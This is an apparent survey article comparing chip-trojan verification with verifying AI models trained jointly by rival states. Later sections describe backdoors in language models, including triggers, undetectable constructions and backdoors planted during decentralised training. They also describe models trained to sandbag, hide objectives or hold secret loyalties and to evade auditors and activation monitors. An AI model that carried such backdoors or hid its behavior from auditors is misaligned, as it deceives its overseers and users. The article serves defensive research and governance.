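| Identical chips, outputs compared | One | Comparator | Yes |

All of these approaches assume an honest design, so a trojan in a licensed block would pass every check. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) partly addresses this with a method that lets a supplier prove that a secret block does exactly what a public specification requires, without revealing anything else about the block except its number of gates and the size of the proof. The buyer would still have to check that the block in the layout is the one the supplier proved correct, and the foundry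 could alter it afterwards.

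## Proposals for hardware that rival states could both trust

A chip buyer distrusts the factory but trusts itself. Two rival states that agreed to limit their AI programs would distrust each other's chips and any device either state supplied to check them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that such agreements may be politically feasible only if states can verify them.

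Most proposals have a prover, the state that runs a data center of AI chips, and a verifier, the state that wants to know what the chips are doing. In an agreement between two powers, each state would play both roles. The prover could plant a trojan in the monitoring equipment so that it reports a forbidden training run as a permitted one. The verifier could plant one that copies the prover's models and sends them abroad. The verifier therefore worries mainly about integrity and the prover about confidentiality, and the same equipment has to satisfy both.

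### The Oxford study of chip production

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford University's AI governance group, examines how states could check the production of advanced chips. It sets out the possible attacks from design through manufacturing, evaluates the existing countermeasures, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

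*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that include trojans in licensed blocks, changes to the doping of transistors, and the substitution of a different piece of silicon during packaging. A software update cannot repair any of these three. The first two can escape a comparison of the chip with its layout, and inspectors watching the foundry would miss the third because the substituted silicon was never there.

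Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would run the checks, and companies would share production data by methods that protect their secrets. This might help with suppliers who refuse to show their files to a rival government. But the inspectors would need the skill to find a doping change in a recent chip, which few laboratories have, and both powers would have reason to pressure the inspectors.

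The study's stated aim is to make trust in hardware measurable instead of assumed. Coleman's panel doubted that anyone could measure it, even for one government checking its own suppliers. Rivals would also have to agree on how much remaining risk to accept.

### A guarantee processor beside each AI chip

One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would equip every AI chip with a small guarantee processor that monitors it and a secure enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicates with, or block work that breaks the agreed rules. *Part III* of a series on the idea (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers three ways for rival states to arrive at a design they could trust.

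The quickest option is to adopt an existing security chip and let every country examine it. But commercial makers usually plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state, and they rush their products to market. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a hardware security expert who said that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had gotten hold of. Aarne and Petrie prefer open designs such as OpenTitan, which anyone can study. Even then, reviewers might miss a weakness that the designers put in deliberately. People have long suspected the NSA of doing this to two public cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

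The second way is to design the device together from the start. Each side would have to justify every choice to the other, so a choice that made sense only as a hidden weakness would probably attract attention. Aarne and Petrie think this might be especially necessary for the enclosure, because engineers know less about proving that physical defenses are sound than about proving that a logic design is correct.

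If the two sides can't work together even that closely, each can make its own guarantee processor to a common specification. The device runs only while the two processors give the same output. This resembles ordering the same chip from two foundries that are unlikely to conspire. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from, for example, 5% of the AI chip's cost to 10%.

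Duplication still requires a part that both sides trust, because something has to compare the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting the comparator with nested enclosures, one from each bloc. If a mismatch locks the device, either bloc could also sabotage the other's AI chips by building a processor that starts giving wrong answers on a chosen date.

Aarne and Petrie also consider an arrangement in which each bloc makes the security equipment for the other's chips. Each would then have a strong incentive to make equipment that the other could not defeat. They think this could work for the enclosure but probably not for the guarantee processor, which poses a similar danger because its maker could use a deliberate flaw to restrict the other side's chips.

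### Oversight of the factory

An agreed design is a reference that both sides accept, but the factory still has to follow it. Aarne and Petrie propose oversight by an international body, by the main member states separately, or by both. The measures include:

- locking the manufacturing machines to the approved design, so that any change needs permission from the body's representative;
- keeping cameras and staff from each major bloc in the plants at all times;
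- having someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, at a facility chosen at random;
- taking about one finished device in 1,000 for much more extensive tests, and imaging at least some of those chips in detail;
- distributing the remaining devices to customers at random.

A government that accredits a foundry relies on people it has vetted itself. When rival states must both trust the hardware, one of them may distrust the plant's owner, so its inspectors watch production at the machines. Their presence addresses a weakness in the American plans for checking production data, which depended on the foundry's own records.

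The sample protects well against large-scale tampering and poorly against small-scale tampering. If an attacker alters n devices, the chance that at least one enters a 1-in-1,000 sample is 1 − 0.999^n:

| Altered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A state that wanted to train a large forbidden model would need to alter many devices, so checking a sample of devices would probably reveal the tampering. But Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker who wants to remove a powerful model from the protected system may need to alter only one device.

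Random distribution makes that attack less predictable but may not prevent it. Suppose a state alters ten devices and its data centers buy a tenth of all production. The chance that at least one altered device reaches those data centers is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, while the chance of catching one in the sample is only 1%. The state would still have to get the alterations past the staff and cameras in the plant.

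The sampling looks affordable. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million data center processors in 2023. Sampling one in 1,000 would mean imaging one guarantee processor from each of about 4,000 devices. At the NDIA group's 2017 prices of $100,000 to $500,000 per chip, that would cost between $400 million and $2 billion. All the data center processors shipped that year would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

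The technology is not yet ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that the approach in general would take two to five years, although engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two and then retrofit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the approach among the mechanisms that still lack working prototypes. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and another 4 years before they are widespread. It also reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least mature.

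Ansari argues that such hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because no one can make tampering impossible. This is a sensible standard for violations that take months, since the other side can respond before they are complete. It is less reassuring for model theft, which nobody can undo.

### Monitoring a data center without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues proposed monitoring the cables between a data center and the outside world instead of the chips inside, so that the two sides would not need a processor they both trust. A state that secretly trained a forbidden model in the data center would have difficulty getting it out. The design builds on earlier proposals by Baker's team and by Harack and colleagues, who suggested a "digital perimeter" that records traffic at the boundary of a group of computers.

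All traffic passes through a gateway. For data leaving the building, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. A device called a warden overwrites the parts of each packet's address label that the sender could otherwise choose freely and use to carry a hidden message.
2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
3. Another processor computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that nobody can turn back into the original.
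4. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover stores the data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to a protected facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result.

The processor that computes the hashes belongs to the verifier's side, so the prover needs to know that it sends only the hashes. A passive optical splitter lets the prover check this. It divides the light in a fiber into two paths that carry the same signal, and it contains no logic in which anyone could hide a trojan. The prover receives a copy of everything sent to the verifier, computes the hashes independently and compares them.

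The verifier's processor might still signal through tiny variations in the timing or color of its light. To prevent this, a device that the prover controls receives and retransmits the hashes. Another splitter sends a copy of that device's output back to the verifier's equipment, so the verifier can check that the hashes haven't been changed.

The warden needs random values to write over the address labels, and anyone who controlled those values could use them to send messages. The prover and verifier therefore generate the values together by a joint coin flip. Each picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they match. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side picked at random, the result is random and the other side can't steer it. Both can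 check through splitters that the warden used the agreed values.

Each hash must also cover enough data that the verifier cannot guess the contents. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and read the prover's traffic by looking up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, or many packets at once, which leaves too many combinations to try.

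Random checks on records follow the same formula as random checks on chips. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. Unlike opening a chip, checking a record takes only some computing time and leaves the record intact, so the two sides can repeat the check if they disagree about the result.

The team estimates that the design could cover data centers with more than 100,000 AI chips, using hardware already on the market. Even with very wasteful storage, the drives for a year of records would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. But nobody has built the gateway. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built wardens that handle links of that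 speed, so closing the gap may be mostly an engineering problem.

The main remaining leak is through the models' outputs. Repeated runs of a model don't always agree exactly, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and a prover could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster could leak tens of megabits a second this way, far more than through any other channel they identified. In their worst case, with 200,000 chips, a one-terabyte model could leak in less than three days. Closing the leak depends on making computations exactly repeatable or removing the differences from the outputs.

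The gateway also doesn't directly detect secret work inside the building. It makes large results hard to remove, but a short, valuable answer could escape through a much smaller leak. The design depends on guards and inspectors having ruled out every other path, including radio signals and the power lines. Instead of trusting a processor, the states would have to seal a building, which is probably easier to inspect but much larger.

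*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft on the forum LessWrong, recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make advanced processors that two rival states could trust, and instead have each side's devices check the other's. The parts that both sides must be able to inspect would be simple optical ones. If inspecting a part would destroy it, staff could replace it with a spare and send the original to a laboratory at short notice.

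One reader of the draft objected that the two states would at least need a trustworthy way to track chips, because a hidden data center would have no gateway. The author agreed but left the problem to others. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees have the same gap, since their rules don't apply to chips made without a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie's proposal would need a registry of chips and factories, with inspections and help from intelligence agencies.

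### A data center that both sides could trust

The facility that repeats the prover's computations raises the problem of trust again, because it must handle the prover's models and data in readable form. Scher and Thiergart call it a mutually trusted data center. The prover would give it the records of a training run, and the facility would repeat short segments of the run. The verifier would learn only whether the results matched those the prover claimed.

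They rated its feasibility as medium and estimated that it would take one to six years. The facility might need new AI chips, because mutual confidence in existing ones would probably be hard to achieve. States with enough political will could start sooner with simpler precautions, such as strict limits on how much information leaves the building and on-site staff who have little outside contact.

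Baker and colleagues proposed dividing the security of such a facility according to what each side fears, so that neither has to take the other's word on its main concern. The verifier supplies, guards and runs the computers, so it can believe the results. The prover supervises their use and controls the space around them. It limits outside communication to the agreed data, blocks radio signals with a metal cage if necessary, and checks people for storage devices as they leave.

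If the verifier repeats the work on the same type of chip that the prover used, it may be relying on a chip that the prover's side designed or made. A trojan in that chip could produce whatever answer the prover had claimed. The verifier could instead have the prover convert its program to run on chips the verifier trusts. The verifier could also simulate the prover's chips in software, but an expert told Baker's team that this would multiply the cost by about 10,000, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

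The LessWrong draft suggests giving the untrusted chip the inputs but not the claimed answer, then using a small trusted device to compare the chip's output with that answer. A trojan without access to the answer can't fake a match, so the chip has to do the computation. A possible weakness is that the prover supplies the inputs and might hide the answer in them for the trojan to find.

The two sides would also need to agree on what a failed check means. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software bug, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the verifier treated every error as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it accepted every excuse, cheating would be safe. The draft recommends measuring the normal rate of errors beforehand and agreeing on a procedure for investigating errors beyond that rate.

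### Electronics for nuclear inspections

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem for much longer. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it works, so the measuring device must report only the answer. According to the LessWrong draft, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics for nuclear treaty verification that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

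If a device is simple, the two sides can make several copies and choose among them at random. Suppose the host country supplies ten, and the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host has altered one copy, it succeeds only if the inspector picks that copy, a chance of 1 in 10. If it has altered two or more, the inspector always opens at least one of them. The procedure works only if the inspector can recognize an alteration, which is far more likely in a circuit with a few thousand transistors than in one with billions.

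Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart only one in every 1,000 AI chips, because at $30,000 each it would be too expensive to take apart nine for every one used. Optical splitters are cheap and simple enough for that stricter test.

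## Inspecting a jointly trained model compared with inspecting a chip

Developers who train an AI model together can inspect it without destroying any copies. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and each developer can examine the exact file it will use.

### A file instead of an object

Photographing a chip under a microscope is slow, and dust can hide some of the cells. A computer can read every weight in a model exactly. The weights are also easy to copy, and two developers can compare hashes to confirm that their copies are identical.

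A foundry can put a trojan in just one chip out of a thousand, so a buyer has to open many chips. Copies of a model with the same hash can be treated as identical, so inspecting one covers them all, and a partner who altered a copy would change its hash. If two inspectors disagree about a model, each can repeat the other's test on the same file, whereas a chip inspector may have destroyed the evidence. Developers can also train a suspect model further to try to remove a trojan, but nobody can remove extra gates from a finished chip.

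| | Finished chip | Jointly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it | Pictures, with dust and errors | Exact |
| Effect of inspection | Usually destroys the chip | None |
| What one inspection covers | One chip, or the batch if the trojan is in the masks | Every copy with the same hash |
| Later repair | New chips | Further training |
| Purpose of each part | Listed in the cell library | Mostly unknown |
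| Reference for comparison | The layout | None |

Because weights are easy to copy, anyone who can inspect them can also steal them. A matching hash confirms only which file is in storage. A computer with a trojan in its own chips could load the agreed model and run another, so the partners still need some assurance about their hardware.

### No drawing of the correct weights

The inspectors in the 2023 microscope trial could find altered cells because the layout showed which cell belonged in each position. No comparable document lists the correct value of each weight in a model. Training adjusts the weights from a random starting point, and two runs without tampering that start from different random numbers produce different values for almost every weight, so such differences are not evidence of tampering.

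The partners could repeat a training run with the same data and random numbers. If they could make the computation exactly repeatable, a mismatch between the two resulting models would show that someone had departed from the agreed procedure. But if one partner had slipped harmful examples into the agreed data, both runs would produce the same backdoor.

A chip buyer faces this problem when a supplier hides a trojan in a licensed block. The buyer is better off than partners training a model jointly, because the block has a specification and its supplier can prove mathematically that the block meets it. Nobody can write a complete specification of how a language model should answer every question.

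### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The lack of a reference matters more because backdoors don't always leave a recognizable trace in the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some models a backdoor leaves no trace that anyone could find with a realistic amount of computing.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. An honest training method produces a classifier h, which outputs 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. A dishonest company uses another method, which produces a classifier h′ and a secret key. With the key, the company can change any application x very slightly, into x′, so that h′(x′) = −h′(x). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

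|Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing at whether the classifier is honest.

One construction in the paper, which works on any classifier, adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If an application contains a valid hidden signature, the classifier reverses its decision. A bank that could run the classifier but not read its weights would never find the backdoor. If the bank read the weights, it might notice the signature check, but it still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

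Another construction withstands an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The dishonest company follows the prescribed method on the bank's own data but draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If the sum was 1.3, it becomes roughly −1.3, and an approval turns into a refusal.

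An inspector who could tell these numbers from ordinary random ones could also solve lattice problems, which cryptographers use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The guarantee therefore depends on these problems being hard, which is widely accepted but unproven.

The theorem doesn't establish that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues called their construction a proof of concept because developers normally train all the layers of a modern network, which might destroy a pattern in the starting numbers. The backdoor also may not give its owner much of an advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the lattice-based version.

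Bogdanov and colleagues extended undetectability to a class of deep networks, even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. It requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses n input numbers into m. No test can distinguish the altered model from an honest one with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses the input 10,000-fold, that limit is about 1%. Language models don't normally have such a layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) mentions a construction that covers language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

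All these attackers control the random numbers or the weights. A partner that contributes only training examples has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter training only through the labels on examples. If training on labeled examples teaches a model a rule for when to misbehave, a defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

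Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the proof assumes the defender already has examples showing which inputs set off the backdoor, and partners who suspect each other may have none. It also covers only recovering the rule, not detecting that one exists.

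These results give rivals a reason to generate the random numbers by a joint coin flip, as in the data center gateway, and to prevent any partner from writing weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested combining such a coin flip with proof that the training ran correctly.

### Blind audits

Auditors have tried to find planted behavior in language models without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Every team examined a model with a hidden objective, so the exercise did not measure false alarms.

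*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. A red team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Two of them deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and the other three were honest. The red team also gave models harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors could compare each model with a weaker one they knew was benign.

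After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals, the auditors had judged one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two dishonest models and flagged all three honest ones. They then spent another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, and judged two correctly, where coin flips would have averaged 2.5. Five models are too few to estimate the auditors' success rate, but the game shows that a determined adversary can make honest models look dishonest. A partner could use this to discredit a sound model or to hide a real backdoor among false leads.

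Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the test many times. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret preference for one country's interests, and trained it not to admit the behavior. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

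With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which another model wrote many passages for the inspected model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. How the behavior was trained into the model mattered about as much as the tool. The success rate averaged across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from examples of the behavior and had been trained more thoroughly not to reveal it.

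These figures probably understate what a stronger agent could find, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025. But the agent's task was easier than a real audit, because every model had something to find and the agent could be wrong nine times without penalty. An auditor deciding whether to accept a jointly trained model can't count on either condition.

Each rival can guess whom a backdoor would favor, which gives it one useful clue. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models that secretly favored a particular party under certain conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to detect the loyalty even when they knew what kind of behavior to look for. Telling them which party the model favored helped only modestly.

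### Scanners that search for triggers

Trying every possible trigger is impractical for a model, as it is for a chip. A four-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 6 × 10^18 possible forms, roughly a third of the number of 64-bit patterns. But a trigger that a model has learned is less exact than one made of gates, which gives no response to a partial match. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a learned trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token is enough, which would cut the search to 50,000 candidates.

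The company's scanner also relies on the fact that models tend to memorize the examples that taught them a backdoor. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and checks whether they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt or make its answers unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at a 95% confidence level. Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code.

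*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted earlier version from those of the suspect, then ranks tokens by how strongly the changes act on them, relative to the changes in a few clean models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The method flagged none of six clean models. But when the attacker knew the test and trained the model to pass it, the method failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before. These models had well under a billion weights.

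The closest thing to a comparison with a layout comes from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. It works with activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes an input:

1. The auditor chooses a public model and assumes it is clean.
2. The auditor trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's.
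3. Both models process a much broader set of prompts, in 518 groups.
4. The auditor ranks the groups by how far the two models' activations still differ.

The public model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behavior, but it doesn't learn a backdoor that the training prompts never set off. In one test, the suspect model responded to obsessive remarks about Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain. The gap between the two models was 6.1 standard deviations above the average group's for neutral prompts about Harry Potter, and 2.7 above it for obsessive remarks about other fiction. An auditor could follow such leads to find the trigger.

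The method ranked relevant prompts better than chance for all eight backdoored models. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to evade the test, its backdoor responded to only 13% to 48% of triggers, down from 100%. They tried this with only one backdoor. They also hand-picked a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which makes the rankings look somewhat better than they would in a fully blind search. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary prompt resembles it, so the rankings give the auditor no clues about it.

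| Test | Model size (billions of weights) | Planted behavior found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind audit without training, Taylor and colleagues | 70 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| AI agent with its best tool, Sheshadri and colleagues | 70 | 58.0% of runs | Not tested |
| Microsoft scanner, fixed responses | 0.27 to 14 | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Reading the weights, Khilar | Under 1 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

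Detection has worked best on small models and against attackers who did not try to hide. IARPA, which had earlier funded the split-manufacturing program, saw a similar pattern in its TrojAI program. Resilience Media (2026) reports that researchers made large sets of clean and altered models and asked outside teams to tell them apart. According to Khilar, the program concluded that analyzing weights works best on smaller models with clean reference models available, and much less well on large, complex ones.

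Rivals may have trouble finding a suitable reference model. Each could use a model it had trained alone and therefore trusted, but a joint project would presumably aim for something better than either had made before. Independently trained models also have innocent differences, such as which requests they refuse, and these could hide a backdoor or be mistaken for one.

### Tools that read a model's internals

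Interpretability tools are meant to explain what a model's activations represent, which could partly make up for the missing layout. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, five such tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest. One tool revealed internal features related to programming tests in a model that cheated on such tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

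*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger caused a switch from English to French or German. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely prevented the switch. Some features elsewhere in the model did control the switch. An inspector who finds and removes a feature that responds to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

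Catching a trigger in use may be easier than finding it beforehand. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered inputs from ordinary ones, even for a model trained to evade monitors that read activations. Such detection resembles the verifier chip, which rejects a false result when it occurs. But if one input in a million contains a trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

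### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove some harm even if nobody can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and is harmless if there are none.

One example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two answers, so that u cancels out. With n = 100, x = 20, y = 30 and u = 57, the program computes 77 and 73, and their sum is 150, or 50 modulo 100.

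The user never asks for x + y directly, so it doesn't matter if that question is one of the bad ones. If the errors are independent, one attempt goes wrong about 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 101 attempts, the chance that most are wrong is about 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that related methods work for models whose correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, including linear functions and polynomials. These methods assume nothing about the model that the user couldn't check directly, so they work even if its maker is entirely dishonest. But the user has to know that the correct answers follow such a pattern. No one has found a comparable pattern for a language model's answers, and a user can't add a random number to a question about law and subtract it from the reply.

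Testing amplification protects chips similarly, by splitting each input into random-looking shares. This works because the chip's specification defines exactly how to recombine the results.

Proofs of correct computation are less useful for inspecting a jointly trained model than for inspecting a chip. A proof can show that a chip ran the agreed model on a given input and reported the true output, which protects the partners from a dishonest data center. But it doesn't protect them from flaws in the model itself. If the agreed weights contain a backdoor, the harmful output also comes with a valid proof.

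Further training is a more practical way to clean a language model. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both dishonest models. Honest models sometimes improved too, which made the method unreliable for detecting sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues still recommend it for removing possible sandbagging. Training on other tests did not work, so the auditors had to know where the model might be holding back. Models with a planted password may also be easier to correct than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

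Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments by Anthropic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites later work in which training a model against disturbances to its internal signals removed backdoors more effectively, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

An attacker can also make a model resist later training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone who controls the weights can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under standard training. The partners would probably notice that their training had no effect, and could then reject the model. They wouldn't have that warning if a backdoor survived while the rest of the model improved.

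## Dividing a model's training among rivals

Inspecting a finished model can miss a backdoor, so partners also have reason to control the training. Suppose developers A and B want to share a language model for writing software. A fears that B will plant a trigger phrase that makes the model put security holes in A's code, and B fears the same from A. They could split the training so that neither sees all of it, have a neutral site do it, each run the full training and compare results, use a small trusted checker, or watch the whole process together.

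Nobody appears to have published a training run by two parties who fear each other as much as A and B do. But strangers have trained large models together over the internet, and researchers have measured the overhead of various checks. The measurements below come from that work. The comparisons with chips and the conclusions for A and B are untested inferences.

### Giving each side only a part

A language model is a stack of layers, each passing its activations to the next. If rival A holds the lower layers and rival B the upper ones, neither has all the weights, just as the front-end foundry never receives all the wiring of a split chip. During training, activations travel up the stack, and gradients, which indicate how to change each number to reduce the model's errors, travel back down. Researchers call this division split learning, usually when one party also wants to keep its data private.

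*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a large training run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, over 40 days. The model's layers were divided into seven stages, and each machine held one stage. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a comparable setup in a data center. Split manufacturing never divided work this widely, partly because each pair of foundries effectively requires a new manufacturing process, whereas two parts of a model only have to exchange numbers in an agreed format.

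The contributors depended on the organizer, Pluralis Research. Its server admitted new machines and checked their software. Only its own machines averaged the copies of each stage, and they also saved the checkpoints (stored weights) that new contributors loaded. So Pluralis could presumably assemble the whole model, though no contributor could.

Holding back half of a model does not keep that half, or the data, entirely secret. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, covers ways to infer the labels on another party's data, or to reconstruct the data, from the numbers passed between the halves. As in a proximity attack on a split chip, the visible part carries information about the hidden part. According to the survey, backdoors are also harder to detect in split learning than in ordinary training, because the parties exchange only intermediate results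 and never see each other's raw data.

Splitting a chip's manufacture makes it harder for a saboteur to find a particular wire, such as UNLOCK, but a saboteur in a training run doesn't need to locate particular weights, because training adjusts the weights to produce the desired behavior. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controlled one middle stage of a small four-stage model. The attacker saw neither the prompts nor the answers, yet planted a backdoor that made the finished model comply with 94% of harmful requests containing a trigger, while barely changing its ordinary performance. The backdoor still worked about 60% of the time after further safety training. One that the attacker added all at once at the start did not survive, which suggests that whichever partner trains last has an advantage. The attacker had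 a copy of the public model that the others were adapting, so the result may not apply to training from scratch.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts trusted machines between the stages to look for sabotage. The machines compare each worker's activations and gradients with a running average for that stage and exclude workers that stray too far. In tests with up to 176 workers, the method usually caught sabotage strong enough to ruin the training but sometimes missed weaker attacks. A backdoor that hardly affects ordinary performance is probably closer to the weaker attacks. The method also assumes that fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious, which is false if A and B each run half of them and either one cheats.

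The partners could divide the data instead. Each would keep a full copy of the model, train it on its own examples for a while, and then combine its changes with the other's. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of this kind that anyone could join. At least 70 participants, each with eight or more Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text.

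A validator decided whose changes to include in each round. It applied a participant's update, measured whether the model's errors on a small batch of text went down, and gave a negative score to anyone whose update helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them. The system also scaled each update so that no participant could dominate the average. The validator's tests measure how useful an update is, but a useful update can still contain a backdoor. Whoever runs the validator has considerable power over the model, so A and B would have to agree on who that is.

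Other filters look for the backdoor itself. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that one dishonest organization could pass a backdoor to others that had never seen a harmful example. When each organization screened what its neighbors sent, the attack's success rate among the attacker's neighbors fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. Part of this protection depends on having several organizations, since a backdoor that gets past one can still be caught by others. *SecureSplit* (2026), a defense for split learning, assumes that most of the training data are harmless. If only two rivals train a model and one cheats, there is no honest majority and no third organization to catch what the other rival misses.

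Secure multiparty training would hide more, because it computes on data split into shares so that no single server can read it. However, the version in *Split Happens* (2025) assumes that the servers follow the agreed procedure.

### Training at a neutral site
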